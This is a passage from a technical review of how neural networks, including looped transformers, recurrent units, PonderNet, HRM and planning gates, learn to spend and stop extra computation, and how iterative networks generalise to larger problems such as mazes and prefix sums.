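*Looped Actor* (Rusch, Seyde and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison using transformers, which Ghugare and colleagues did not test. Its network runs one transformer block up to 16 times before each move and can stop early. The paper compares this network with one that applies the block once and with a stack of 16 blocks that each have their own weights. The looped and single-pass networks each have about 0.5 million parameters, and the stack has about 8 million.

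On the unfiltered Sokoban levels, the single-pass network learned almost nothing. The looped network's success rate was roughly twice that of the stack. Rusch and colleagues also trained versions that always made 4, 8 or 16 passes. The 4-pass and 8-pass versions did substantially worse than the network that could stop early, but the 16-pass version matched it. The gains from extra passes are therefore not unique to the IRU.

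On robot tasks, extra computation helped on average, but it made little difference whether it came from repeated passes or separate layers. Across 20 OGBench tasks, the single-pass network succeeded 33.0% of the time, the stack 68.5% and the looped network 69.7%. Reusing weights seems to matter more in puzzles where each stage of the solution requires similar reasoning.

Extra computation hardly mattered in one OGBench environment, where a robot arm had to press buttons in a three-by-three version of Lights Out. The single-pass transformer succeeded 89.9% of the time, compared with 91.4% for the larger computations. The transformer learned from recorded play and faced only five kinds of goal, so this result is not directly comparable with the MLP's 0.5%, but it does show that a network can learn some puzzles of this type without many passes.

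Extra computation can also run in parallel. When Anokhin and colleagues gave their Sokoban networks more computation, performance improved at every depth they tested, because the networks could use more or wider modules side by side. Sequential passes are particularly useful when one part of a calculation depends on the result of another, as with successive rows in Lights Out.

### Success on longer tasks

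Ghugare and colleagues then tested the same networks on tasks that needed more steps than any in training. The IRU did better than the MLP on all six discrete tasks and better than the ResNet on four. It also needed less training than either to reach its level of performance, and its results varied less between runs than the ResNet's.

This is weaker evidence for the benefit of repeated computation than the training results, because the ResNet remained competitive on two of the six tasks. However, the MLP was about the same size as the IRU, so the evidence does support the claim that extra computation can improve horizon generalisation without extra parameters.

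The longer tasks differ in what they require. An agent that has learned to put two boxes on targets can handle four by repeating the same behaviour. The exact version also tests compositional generalisation, because moving a box to the diagonally opposite quarter of the board may require joining two moves between neighbouring quarters that the agent learned separately. The longer Lights Out puzzles need more presses, and because these affect overlapping squares, the agent cannot solve them as a series of independent small puzzles.

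More computation is not the only way to achieve horizon generalisation. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a policy will generalise to longer tasks if it is "invariant to planning", which means that breaking a task into simpler ones gives it no advantage. Suppose the best first move towards a distant room is also the best one towards a doorway on the way there. A policy that treats the two goals alike can use what it learned about the doorway to reach the room. But it has to recognise which nearby goals lie on the way to the distant one, and that may take a lot of computation in a hard puzzle.

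### Better data or better use of data?

A network that computes more might learn faster simply because it explores better, solving more tasks early in training and so collecting more useful experience. To test this, Ghugare and colleagues trained two agents at once. An *active* agent chose all the moves, while a *passive* agent learned only from the active agent's experience. The agents had the same architecture and learning objective but separate weights, and could make different numbers of passes.

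The largest improvement came when the passive agent made five passes, even if the active agent made only one. The active agent performed poorly, but its experience contained almost everything the passive agent needed to perform well.

Giving the active agent more passes had much less effect, slightly improving the passive agent's success on the training tasks and slightly reducing it on the longer ones. A one-pass passive agent that learned from a five-pass agent's experience did worse than a one-pass agent that collected its own. Learning from another agent's data is often difficult, so this result might be due as much to the method as to the lack of computation. That difficulty also makes the five-pass passive agent's success more impressive.

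These results, from the exact Boxpick task with four boxes and the general one with one box to move, are good evidence that most of the benefit on those tasks does not come from exploration. Ghugare and colleagues attribute the benefit to "additional expressivity", meaning that a network with more passes can represent better policies. But it's also possible that both networks can represent a good policy and gradient descent finds it more easily in the one with more passes. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and the MLP's failure on small Lights Out puzzles shows that the difference matters.

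### Why gates help

How much a network benefited from running longer depended on its recurrent block. Ghugare and colleagues replaced the IRU with three alternatives and kept the number of passes the same. An LSTM did slightly better than the IRU, but it was half as fast and had twice as many parameters. A residual block without gates, applied repeatedly, gained less from the extra computation. A version of the IRU with two internal states, which updated at different levels of a hierarchy, also did worse than the plain IRU.

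The gates in the LSTM and the IRU can preserve a partial result until a later pass uses it, or reduce its influence once it is no longer useful. A plain residual block adds an update to its state on every pass. If ten updates of similar size point in the same direction, their total is about ten times as large as a single update, which may disrupt a block that uses the same weights on every pass. This explanation is possible, but the ablation doesn't test it directly.

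The looped transformer provides some support for this idea. It has no LSTM gates, but it scales down the old state before adding new information. For example, if it keeps 90% of the old state and adds 10% of each update, updates of size 1 can never take the state beyond size 1. The actual coefficients are learned and vary between parts of the network, but Rusch and colleagues chose their form to keep the state bounded over many passes. A block that runs repeatedly may therefore need some way to control its state, but not necessarily LSTM gates.

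### Can the best policy need to think?

The policy hierarchy theorem seems to conflict with Hanna and Corrado's proof that an optimal policy never takes a thought action, but the two results cover different sets of policies. Hanna and Corrado identify the best policy among all possible functions, and their proof assumes that the agent can make its eventual move at once. Ghugare and colleagues consider only policies that a limited computer can run, and a program with a time limit may not be able to compute the move in a single turn.

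Suppose that in the task from the hierarchy theorem, a correct answer earns a positive reward R and a wrong one earns 0. A fast policy that takes no thought actions earns nothing on long strings that contain its own text. If it can use thought actions to store unfinished calculations in its thought state, and needs k of them to work through the referee program, it earns γᵏR on those strings. This is more than 0, so thinking is better there even after unlimited training. Whether it is better on average depends on how common such strings are and how much each thought delays the reward. The agent would also have to learn to produce useful partial calculations and continue them.

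Ghugare and colleagues claim that extra computation can be valuable without pretraining or training on several tasks. This holds for the task in the proof, but the experiments support only the part about pretraining, because all of them train a network to reach many different goals. The experiments also don't show that an agent would choose extra computation if it delayed rewards, since the IRU's passes don't delay them.

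*On Computation and Reinforcement Learning* also suggests that a policy that sees the whole board but has too little time to analyse it is in a similar position to one that cannot see part of the board, and that memory may help both. This could explain why the DRC benefits from carrying its state between Sokoban moves even though every board is fully visible. The IRU restarts its calculation at each move, so a network that could continue an earlier calculation might need fewer passes.

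### When computation matters most

Ghugare and colleagues also measured when during an episode the extra passes matter. They took a network that makes five passes and let a one-pass network choose its next n moves before handing control back. If v₅ is the return expected from the five-pass network, the loss is

VoCₙ(s₀) = v₅(s₀) − [r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿv₅(sₙ)]

They call this quantity the *value of compute*. The rewards r₁ to rₙ follow the one-pass network's moves, and sₙ is the state in which it hands back control. Suppose the starting state has a value of 0.80, the one-pass network receives no reward in ten moves, and the state it leaves has a value of 0.75. With γ at 0.99, the part in brackets is about 0.68, so using less computation for those ten moves lowers the value by about 0.12.

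On successful attempts at the exact Boxpick task with four boxes, the loss grew with n. It was greatest in the first half of an episode and fell towards zero as the last boxes reached their targets. An early mistake can leave the agent in a position it hasn't learned to recover from, while the right move near the end is usually easy to find. The Sokoban network's pacing is similar, with most of its loops starting in the first few steps of a level.

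The measure depends on how good the two networks are, so it doesn't show how much computation helps on the task in general. It also averages over many states, some of which may need much more computation than others. But it shows that the five-pass network uses much of its computation on states where one pass would do almost as well.

No IRU could adjust its computation to the state, because the experimenters fixed the number of passes, N, before training. An IRU-(10) makes ten passes whether it is planning a route around several boxes or putting down the last box next to its target. Ghugare and colleagues showed that networks can learn to use extra computation without pretraining, but they did not show that a network can learn how much computation a state needs.

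## How can a network choose how long to compute?

A network needs a halting rule to make ten passes in a crowded position and one in an easy position. Such a rule is awkward to learn by gradient descent, which relies on how the loss changes when a parameter changes slightly. Stopping is a yes-or-no decision, so a slight change usually leaves the number of passes the same. The best-known workarounds come from supervised learning, where every training problem has a known answer.

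### Adaptive Computation Time

Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, replaced the decision with a running total. After each pass n, an extra output unit reads the network's state sₙ and produces a halting value between 0 and 1:

hₙ = σ(W_h sₙ + b_h)

Here σ squeezes any number into that range. The network adds up the halting values and stops at the first pass N where the total reaches 1 − ε. Graves set ε to 0.01, so that a single pass can be enough. The final pass gets what is left over, the *remainder*:

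R = 1 − (h₁ + … + h_N₋₁)

The network returns a weighted average of its outputs from all the passes. Each pass before the last has weight hₙ, and the last has weight R. The network also averages its internal states in the same way before moving to the next input.

Suppose the halting values are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. The total goes from 0.2 to 0.5 to 1.1, so the network stops at the third pass. The remainder is 0.5, so the weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If the three outputs were 0, 0.4 and 1, the network would return 0.62.

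Training adds a charge for time, the *ponder cost*:

ρ = N + R

total loss = task loss + τρ

In the example, the ponder cost is 3 + 0.5 = 3.5. The experimenter chooses τ, the price of time. Because N changes only in jumps, Graves treated it as a constant and let training reduce the cost through R. When the halting value of an earlier pass n rises, the total loss then changes at the rate

∂L/∂y × (yₙ − y_N) − τ

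plus a similar term for the state. L is the task loss, y the averaged output, and yₙ and y_N the outputs of pass n and the final pass. Raising hₙ moves weight from the final output to an earlier one. If the final output is much better, the move increases the task loss by more than τ, so training lowers hₙ and the network tends to run longer. If the two outputs are about equally good, τ dominates and hₙ rises until the network stops a pass sooner.

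Graves tested this on parity. The input has 64 entries, some of them 1 or −1 and the rest 0, and the network must report whether the number of ones is odd. A simple recurrent network that made one pass was wrong almost 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With adaptive computation and a time penalty of 0.03 or less, the mean error fell below 5%.

### PonderNet

Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, replaced the weighted average with a probability distribution over stopping times. After pass n, the network outputs λₙ, the probability of stopping there if it has not stopped already. The overall probability of stopping at pass n is

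pₙ = λₙ × (1 − λ₁) × (1 − λ₂) × … × (1 − λₙ₋₁)

If the halting probabilities are again 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, the network stops at the first pass with probability 0.2, at the second with 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and at the third with 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.336. It stops at a later pass with the remaining probability, 0.224. The trained network makes a random draw after each pass and returns its current output when the draw is "halt".

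Training does not need these draws. It computes many passes and minimises

Σ pₙ L(y, ŷₙ) + β KL(p ‖ prior)

where y is now the correct answer and ŷₙ the output of pass n. The first term averages the losses instead of the outputs, so each output has to be right by itself. If the correct answer is 1, Adaptive Computation Time can reach it by giving equal weight to outputs of −1 and 3. PonderNet would penalise both outputs.

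The second term measures how far the stopping distribution is from a *prior*, a distribution the experimenter chooses in advance, and β sets the weight of this term. PonderNet's prior is geometric. The probability of stopping at pass n is λₚ(1 − λₚ)ⁿ⁻¹, so the average number of passes is 1/λₚ. When λₚ is 0.1, the average is ten passes, and the probability of stopping at exactly the tenth is about 3.9%. The prior replaces the penalty on computation time. It pulls the network towards a chosen average but keeps some probability on every number of passes, so that long computations continue to receive training.

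On parity, PonderNet was more accurate than Adaptive Computation Time and used less computation. Its prior had a mean of ten passes, but it learned to use about three. Banino and colleagues also trained it on inputs with up to 48 non-zero entries and tested it on inputs with 49 to 96. On the test inputs, PonderNet was almost perfectly accurate and increased its passes to five, while Adaptive Computation Time did no better than chance.

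### Halting by Q-learning

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025 for puzzles such as Sudoku, chooses how long to compute in larger units. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) describes it as two recurrent transformer modules with 27 million parameters in total. The low-level module updates its state several times, and then the high-level module updates once. A fixed number of these cycles makes a *segment*, after which the network gives a complete answer. It then either halts or begins another segment from the state it has reached, with a maximum of 16 segments.

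A small halting head makes this choice. It reads the high-level state and estimates two values, Q_halt and Q_continue, which it learns by Q-learning. This is a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the return from each available action and improves the estimates using rewards and its own later estimates. The targets are:

halt: 1 if the present answer is completely correct, otherwise 0

continue: the larger of Q_halt and Q_continue after the next segment

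The network halts when Q_halt is larger than the estimated value of continuing, or when it reaches the cap. Suppose its answer is correct with probability 0.4 after one segment, 0.7 after two and 0.65 after three, with no improvement after that. After the first segment, halting is worth 0.4 and continuing is worth 0.7, so the network continues. After the second, halting is worth 0.7 and continuing is worth 0.65, so it halts.

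These targets include no penalty for computing longer. If another segment would leave the answer equally likely to be correct, halting and continuing have the same value, and small errors in the estimates decide between them. The cap therefore helps limit computation, as τ does in Adaptive Computation Time. The reward for halting also depends on knowing the correct solution. The rest of the network learns from those solutions directly, so only the stopping decision uses reinforcement learning.

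The halting head has its own loss, which affects parameters that the network also uses to solve the puzzle. Zhao, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning*, tested removing this loss from a related network. They trained the network on ARC puzzles, in which a solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. They then adapted it to 233 new puzzles, either with the halting loss at a weight of 0.5 or without it. Adaptive halting stayed on during training in both cases.

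When a fresh copy of the network was adapted to each puzzle, removing the halting loss roughly halved the error on the training examples, from 0.047 to 0.024 in one version. The share of puzzles that version solved within two guesses rose from 42.5% to 46.3%, and the other six versions also improved. But when one network had to learn all 233 puzzles together, every version did better with the halting loss. For the version quoted above, the success rate was 36.9% with the loss and 33.8% without it.

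The halting loss may compete with puzzle-solving when a network adapts to a single puzzle, but may discourage it from fitting too narrowly when it learns many. Zhao and colleagues did not test these explanations. Removing the loss could also have changed how many segments the network ran, because its state kept changing while nothing corrected the head's estimates. The experiment therefore examines the effect of training a halting head and does not show that a network is better off without one.

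### The value of computation

An agent that learns from reward does not know the correct move, so it needs another standard for when to stop. Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Time to Think*, trace one to Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who in 1991 defined the *value of computation* as the expected improvement in a decision minus the cost of computing:

value of computation = E[value of the action chosen after computing] − value of the action chosen now − cost

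The agent should keep thinking while the expected improvement in its choice exceeds the penalty for the extra computation. Suppose its present choice is worth 6 points and further thought has a one-in-five chance of finding a move worth 9. The expected improvement is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 points, so thinking is worthwhile if the penalty is less than that. Thinking has no value if no result could change the agent's move, even if the agent is very uncertain about the position.

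Hanna and Corrado's condition for taking a thought action has the same form, with the discounted delay as the penalty. Ghugare and colleagues' "value of compute" measures how much performance a trained network loses when it computes less, but does not provide a rule for when to stop.

The best stopping point depends on the penalty for each extra pass. Suppose a network finds the right move with probability 0.60 after one pass, 0.80 after two, 0.85 after three and 0.86 after four, and a right move earns 1 point. If the penalty is 0.03 points per extra pass, the network should stop after three passes. At 0.06 it should stop after two, and at 0.25 after one.

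Looking only one pass ahead can also give the wrong answer. If the probabilities are 0.60, 0.60 and 0.90, and each pass carries a penalty of 0.05, the second pass seems not worth running. But the second and third passes together gain 0.30 for a penalty of 0.10. The Sokoban network is in this position when it draws a route back through a long corridor, because the route may not affect the next move until it reaches the entrance. A good estimate of the value of continuing therefore has to include what later passes could achieve. HRM's Q_continue does this, because its target is the best value available after the next segment.

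Estimating the value of computation also takes computation. An agent that did this carefully before every thought could spend all its time deciding whether to think. A trained network can avoid this problem by learning a quick estimate from experience. The estimate can be useful without being very accurate, as long as it takes much less computation than the thinking it controls.

### Stopping when the action settles

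Rusch and colleagues provide the most direct test so far of looping and halting in a policy that learns from reward. Their looped transformer, Looped Actor, produces a probability for each move after every loop. If p_ℓ is the distribution after loop ℓ, it stops at the first loop where

KL(p_ℓ₋₁ ‖ p_ℓ) < 0.001

subject to a minimum of 2 loops and a maximum of 16 in training. For example, suppose the agent has two possible moves. If their probabilities change from 70% and 30% to 65% and 35%, the divergence is about 0.006 and the network continues. If they change only to 69% and 31%, it is about 0.0002 and the network stops.

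This is adaptive compute, but the experimenters supplied the halting rule. The rule has no trainable parameters, and the gradient passes through the loops the network ran but not through the decision to stop. The return includes no penalty for loops. Reward affects the number of loops only indirectly, by changing how quickly the block's output settles.

The theoretical case for adaptive compute is about saving work. Rusch and colleagues adapted the construction behind Ghugare and colleagues' hierarchy theorem to give a family of one-move tasks:

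1. The state is a 0 or 1 followed by n further symbols.
2. If the first symbol is 0, the correct answer is always 0, and an agent needs only to read the input, which takes at most cn steps for some constant c.
3. If it is 1, the agent must work out the answer of a referee program that contradicts any short program whose text appears in the state and which answers within n² steps. This takes at most q(n) steps.
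4. The first symbol is 1 with probability 1/q(n).

An adaptive policy does the hard calculation only when the first symbol is 1, so it takes at most cn + (1/q(n)) × q(n) = cn + 1 steps on average. A policy that spends the same time on every input of a given length must allow more than n² steps, or it will fail on the hard state that contains its own text. With c = 10 and n = 1,000, the adaptive policy would need about 10,000 steps on average and the fixed one more than a million. Both policies earn the full return, so the theorem is only about efficiency. It does not show whether training would find the adaptive policy.

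For the main experiment, Rusch and colleagues trained Looped Actor on the unfiltered Sokoban levels for 100 million moves, using PPO and three random seeds. They compared its loop count with the number of pushes left in the best solution. In solved episodes, the average rose almost steadily from about 6 loops with one push left to more than 10 with 19 left. In failed episodes, the loop count had no meaningful relation to difficulty.

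More than 95% of Looped Actor's runs stopped before the sixteenth loop, which made it over 60% faster than the 16-loop version that had matched its success. Among the fixed versions it outperformed, the eight-loop one was closest to it in computation. Some of the difference in success between these two may reflect extra computation, since Looped Actor averaged more than eight loops in the harder positions. It also made about six loops with only one push left, which suggests that its stopping rule is not especially efficient.

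Later loops did improve the plan, mainly the part that the agent would need soon. Rusch and colleagues trained probes to predict the pushes of an optimal solution from the network's state after different numbers of loops. Between the first loop and the sixteenth, the probes' accuracy rose from 50% to 75% for the next push and from 30% to 45% for the fourth. For the sixteenth push it rose only from 27% to 30%, though both figures are well above the 6% or so expected from guessing.

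A settled move is only a rough sign that more computation has no value. The probabilities may settle because the network has found the answer or because it is stuck. They may also stay the same while the network extends a route elsewhere on the board that does not yet affect the next move. The rule measures how much the last loop changed the move, but the value of computation depends on how much future loops would improve it. This may be why the loop count followed difficulty only in levels that the network could solve.

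Looped Actor also starts afresh at every move. For a fair comparison, Rusch and colleagues removed the DRC's memory between moves. They leave open how adaptive looping should work in a network that can pause a calculation, make a move and then resume it.

### Learning when to call a planner

Reward can train the stopping decision more directly if the agent treats computation as an action that carries a penalty. Designers build much of the planning machinery into most agents of this kind.

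The metacontroller of Hamrick and colleagues (2017) was an early example. Before acting, it can test possible actions with learned predictive models. Model-free training teaches it how many tests to run and which model to use for each, with a penalty for every test. The designers supplied the procedure of proposing an action, predicting its result and revising the proposal.

Thinker's agent learns more of the search procedure, but the length of its search is fixed. Before each real move, it makes a set number of imagined moves in a learned model. It learns which moves to imagine and when to return to the current position to try another line. The maze agent of Jensen and colleagues instead learns when to take another rollout, but its designers supplied the rollout procedure.

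Muppidi and colleagues studied how an agent can decide when to stop planning in games that continue while it plans. They first trained and froze an AlphaZero-style planner, which combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. They then used PPO to train a second, smaller network, the *gate*, to choose how long the planner should run. In Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, the gate chose between one and four frames. During a longer search, the planner's policy network supplied moves without searching, and the agent used the search result on the last frame.

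If the gate chooses k frames, the value of the state is

V(sₜ) = E[rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₜ₊ₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(sₜ₊ₖ)]

The training objective here has no term that penalises computation. The drawback of thinking is whatever goes wrong in the game while the agent relies on quick moves, so the experimenters did not have to set a penalty for time.

They also tested two board games, Hex and Go, in which the board doesn't change while a player thinks, but each player has limited time on the clock. The table gives the average result over 100 episodes, which for the board games is the expected score against opponents.

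| Game | Learned gate | Best fixed budget |
|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 2370 | 2149 |
| Tetris | 45.6 | 27.6 |
| Snake | 16.54 | 14.91 |
| Speed Hex | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Speed Go | 0.59 | 0.51 |

In the first three games, the planner ran 32 simulations per frame whatever the gate chose. A four-frame search put 128 simulations into one move but used no more computation per frame, so the gate's advantage in these games came from the timing of its longer searches. In the clock games, the gate also beat hand-written rules for managing time, the best of which scored 0.46 in Hex and 0.50 in Go.

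The gate's choices fit the value of computation. In Tetris, it nearly always chose the shortest search when the board was almost empty and any reasonable placement would do, and it searched longer when the board was crowded. In Pac-Man, it reacted quickly when a ghost was near and searched longest when the ghosts were far away. Muppidi and colleagues say that the gate plans deeply when a state is dangerous, but this describes Tetris and Snake better than Pac-Man, where a nearby ghost makes a good move more important but also makes delay riskier.

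*When to Plan* (Labiosa and Hanna, 2026) gave an agent a choice between reacting and planning. Its reactive policy consisted of four networks trained to imitate a planner on half of the tasks. The planner used A\* search with a perfect model of the environment, and could plan a short, medium or long way ahead. A separate *meta-policy*, trained with PPO, chose which to use. Its inputs were the four networks' uncertainty, the distance to the goal, its previous choice and a short history of all three.

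The agent lost 1 point for every move and another 0.5k points for making a plan of k moves. Planning and carrying out ten moves therefore carried a penalty of 15 points, compared with 10 for the same moves by the reactive policy, so planning was worthwhile only when it prevented enough wasted moves.

| Task | Return with learned choice | Best fixed strategy | Share of choices to react |
|---|---|---|---|
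| Box pushing | −24.3 | −44.7, medium plans | 44% |
| Robot arm | −12.2 | −30.0, long plans | 77% |
| Key and door | −25.1 | −27.2, medium plans | 24% |
| Maze | −19.3 | −24.5, long plans | 51% |
| Navigation | −39.6 | −41.2, short plans | 20% |

The box-pushing task is a small version of Sokoban with three boxes on a six-by-six board. In this task, the meta-policy used long plans for the rest of its choices and never used short or medium ones, although always making long plans returned only −59.8. The meta-policy's return fell from −24.3 to −73.9 without the uncertainty signal, and to −110.7 without the history. The agent therefore needed evidence about when its quick moves were likely to fail, and the designers had chosen that evidence by hand.

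When Labiosa and Hanna increased the penalty for planning, the meta-policy planned less often but kept roughly the same mix of short, medium and long plans. They conclude that it had learned when to plan but not how long to plan. That conclusion may be too strong, because the meta-policy did change the mix when they added a little random noise to the results of moves. Long plans fell from about 20% of choices to 5%, since errors accumulate when an agent follows a long plan without checking it.

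In another experiment, the reactive policy kept learning from the planner's moves. As the reactive policy improved, the meta-policy called the planner less often, until it used only quick moves. Hanna and Corrado's corridor agent also stopped thinking once it could act well without thinking.

The agents differ in which parts come from training and which from the designers:

| Agent | When to stop | What to compute | Model | Search |
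|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metacontroller | learned | learned | learned | supplied |
| Thinker | fixed number of steps | learned | learned | learned |
| Maze agent of Jensen and colleagues | learned | routes sampled from its own policy | learned | supplied rollouts |
| Muppidi and colleagues | learned choice of four budgets | determined by the planner | supplied | supplied |
| Labiosa and Hanna | learned choice of reacting or three plan lengths | determined by the planner | supplied | supplied |
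| Looped Actor | supplied threshold | learned | no separate model | no separate search |

A network can learn from reward when to use a planner that already works. Looped Actor shows that a network can also learn the computation itself from reward when the designers supply the stopping rule. Learning both the computation and when to stop is harder, because the value of another step depends on what the network has learned to do with it. The metacontroller and the maze agent come closest to this, but both also learn to predict the results of actions, and both use a supplied procedure for imagining them.

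### How the choice goes wrong

A network may learn to always use the smallest number of steps. Early in training, a second pass often changes the output without improving it. If training penalises computation time, it then discourages the second pass, leaving fewer chances to make that pass useful. Suppose a gate that learns by trial and error chooses a long computation 1% of the time. In 10,000 decisions, the network trains on long computations only about 100 times. Short ones improve faster, which makes the gate even less likely to choose long ones.

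Muppidi and colleagues avoided this problem by starting with planners that already worked, as did Labiosa and Hanna. The gate could then learn from the start which positions benefited from more search. Choosing the minimum is sometimes right, though. In Labiosa and Hanna's experiment, planning wasted time once the reactive policy could handle every task.

Graves reports the opposite collapse in networks trained without a ponder cost, which penalises computation time. They tend to run for as long as possible, because this postpones their predictions and the resulting errors. He set a limit of 100 passes as a safeguard, and HRM's cap has a similar role.

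A penalty on computation stops a network from computing endlessly, but its size, τ, is difficult to set. Graves trained 20 networks at each of many values of τ and found that their behaviour was quite sensitive to it. When τ was low, the networks solved parity accurately but used very different numbers of passes. Banino and colleagues found that the same method solved their version of the task at only a few values of τ, and that results varied widely between random seeds. A suitable τ also depends on the scale of the task loss, since doubling every reward or error without changing τ halves the penalty's relative weight.

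A badly chosen measure of time can also let a network run for many passes with only a small penalty. Graves tried penalising the expected number of passes, treating the halting values as probabilities, but the network still ran until their total reached the threshold. Suppose the first value is 0.98, the next eight are 0 and the tenth is 1. The total stays below 0.99 until the tenth pass, so the network makes ten passes, yet the expected number is only 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.18. Graves's networks learned to do this. They also learned to make the final pass's output so large that it dominated the average despite its very small weight.

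Sometimes training doesn't include computations as long as the problem requires. PonderNet failed on parity only when λₚ was 0.9, which corresponds to an average of about 1.1 passes. During training, Banino and colleagues ran the network until its total probability of having stopped exceeded 95%. A network that followed the prior set by this λₚ would reach 99% after two passes, so it would never be trained on a third. With λₚ at 0.1, the same rule would allow 29 passes.

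Wang and colleagues dealt with this by sometimes forcing HRM to run for a random minimum of between 2 and 16 segments during training. This gives the halting head examples of the results of longer computation, even when its current estimates would have led it to stop. However, the forced minimum also uses computation on problems that don't need it, and it cannot provide examples beyond the cap. Looped Actor has the same limit, since it never ran for more than 16 loops in training and its block wasn't trained to improve a calculation after that.

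## Do learned iterative procedures work on problems larger than those in training?

Some networks keep improving an answer when run for far longer than in training. Researchers have trained them on small problems and then run them for hundreds or thousands of passes on much larger ones. Most of this work uses supervised training, in which the loss compares the network's answer with the full solution square by square.

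Such experiments can show whether a network can learn a procedure that keeps working when it runs for longer, and what makes the procedure break down. They can't show that training with reward would lead to the same procedure. The solution to a maze identifies every square on the path, whereas a reward at the goal indicates only that some sequence of moves succeeded, and an untrained agent may never reach the goal. But in both cases the network has to learn the intermediate steps of the computation without being shown them.

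### Easy-to-hard experiments

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, trained networks on easy versions of three tasks and tested them on harder ones:

- **Prefix sums.** The input is a string of bits, and each output bit shows whether the number of ones so far is odd. The string 1001 becomes 1110. Training used 10,000 strings of 32 bits, and the tests used 40 and 44 bits.
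- **Mazes.** The network receives a picture of a maze and marks the shortest path. Training used 50,000 mazes of 9 by 9 pixels, and the test used mazes of 13 by 13. Walls take up pixels too, so these mazes have only 5 by 5 and 7 by 7 cells.
- **Chess puzzles.** The network marks the squares where the best move starts and ends. Training used 600,000 puzzles with a difficulty rating below 1,385, and the test used harder ones.

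The recurrent networks repeated one block of four convolutional layers. The feedforward networks had the same layers but separate weights in each. At a depth of 48 layers, the recurrent network solved 35% of the 40-bit strings and the feedforward network 23%. With extra iterations, recurrent networks solved more than 90% of the longer strings. Feedforward networks with up to 528 layers solved at most 53% of the 40-bit strings.

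A network trained with 20 iterations solved about half of the larger mazes when run for 20 iterations, and more than 70% when run for 25. Extra iterations brought only a modest gain on chess puzzles. Chess is also the hardest case to interpret, because a puzzle's rating reflects how often people fail it and may be a poor measure of how much computation it needs.

Schwarzschild and colleagues scored each recurrent network on its output at the iteration where it was most confident, a simple halting rule. This was useful because the networks sometimes reached a correct answer and then changed it. In one example maze, the network produced the right path at the seventh and eighth iterations, then changed a few pixels at the ninth.

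### Overthinking

Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, gave the name *overthinking* to this failure, in which a network loses a correct answer when it runs for more steps than it needs. They suspected two causes. The earlier networks received the problem only once, at the start, so small errors in the internal state could gradually corrupt their memory of it. These networks were also always trained with the same number of iterations, so they could learn behaviour that worked only at a particular iteration, such as the fifth.

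The first remedy was to feed the problem x back in at every iteration, along with the previous state φ:

φₖ = r(φₖ₋₁, x)

The second was to train from random intermediate states. The network runs for a random number of iterations n, and training discards the gradients from these. Training then teaches the network to reach the solution from the resulting state in k more iterations, where k is also random and n + k is at most 30. The network therefore has to improve whatever partial solution it starts from, and has no reliable way to count its iterations.

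| Task | Trained on | Tested on | Both remedies | Input re-fed only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix sums | 32 bits | 512 bits | 97% | about 97%, in twice as many iterations | 0% |
| Mazes | 9 by 9 | 59 by 59 | 97% | 83% | failed |

The best maze network also solved 74 of 100 mazes of 201 by 201 pixels and got a single pixel wrong in 20 others. It solved an 801-by-801 maze in 20,000 iterations, though it had trained with at most 30. On chess puzzles slightly harder than those in training, the two remedies raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points. They also kept accuracy steady, while the other recurrent networks became much less accurate after about 70 iterations.

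Several interventions suggest why the remedies work. After a network had solved a maze, Bansal and colleagues replaced its whole state with zeros, and it solved the maze again. When they gave it the state from a different maze, it returned to the solution of the maze in its input. When they moved the goal two steps closer, it corrected its path within a few iterations. A network that keeps comparing its state with the problem can repair an error at any time, so errors do not have to accumulate over thousands of iterations.

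They also ran a preliminary test of a loss that encourages speed by weighting errors more heavily at later iterations. Networks trained this way solved only 72% of the 512-bit strings. They solved 94% of 33-by-33 mazes but none of the 59-by-59 ones. The time penalties in many halting methods may have the same drawback, since the quickest procedure for small problems may not extend to large ones. If extra iterations do no harm, a halting rule matters less, because it would only save time.

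### Path independence

Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, proposed a more general explanation. A computation is *path independent* if, for a given input, it ends up in the same place wherever it began. Take two rules for updating a number:

x ← x + 1

x ← (x + 1)/2

The first rule's result depends on the starting number and on how many times the rule runs. The second rule approaches 1 from any starting number. Starting from 0, it gives 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and starting from 9, it gives 5, 3 and 2. Running it longer brings the result closer to 1, and an error along the way delays this but doesn't change the number it approaches.

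This also explains why the network needs continued access to the problem. A path-independent network ends in the same state whatever state it starts from, so if the problem entered only through the starting state, the final state would not depend on the problem.

To measure path independence, Anil and colleagues ran a network on two problems until it settled, swapped the two final states, and ran it again. If each run returned to its original end state, the score is close to 1. They then searched for starting states that would lead the network astray:

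| Network | Task | Path-independence score | Accuracy | Accuracy from the worst start found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| path independent | 13-by-13 mazes | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| path dependent | 13-by-13 mazes | 0.32 | 87% | 0% |
| path independent | 64-bit prefix sums | 0.99 | 100% | 100% |
| path dependent | 64-bit prefix sums | 0.62 | 67% | 0% |

Across many networks, a higher path-independence score went with better accuracy on harder problems. Something else could have caused that correlation, so the researchers retrained 12 prefix-sum networks in different ways. Starting half of the training examples from random noise and varying the number of iterations each made the networks more path independent and more accurate. A penalty that discouraged path independence made them less path independent and less accurate. This is good evidence that path independence contributes to accuracy, although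 each change to the training may also have affected accuracy in other ways.

A path-independent network's state can keep changing. Some of Anil and colleagues' networks ended in a *limit cycle*, repeating the same few states forever, and still gave correct answers. A path-independent network could also reach the same wrong answer from every starting state. Anil and colleagues limit their claim to networks that already do well on the training problems.

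### Mazes that differ in more than size

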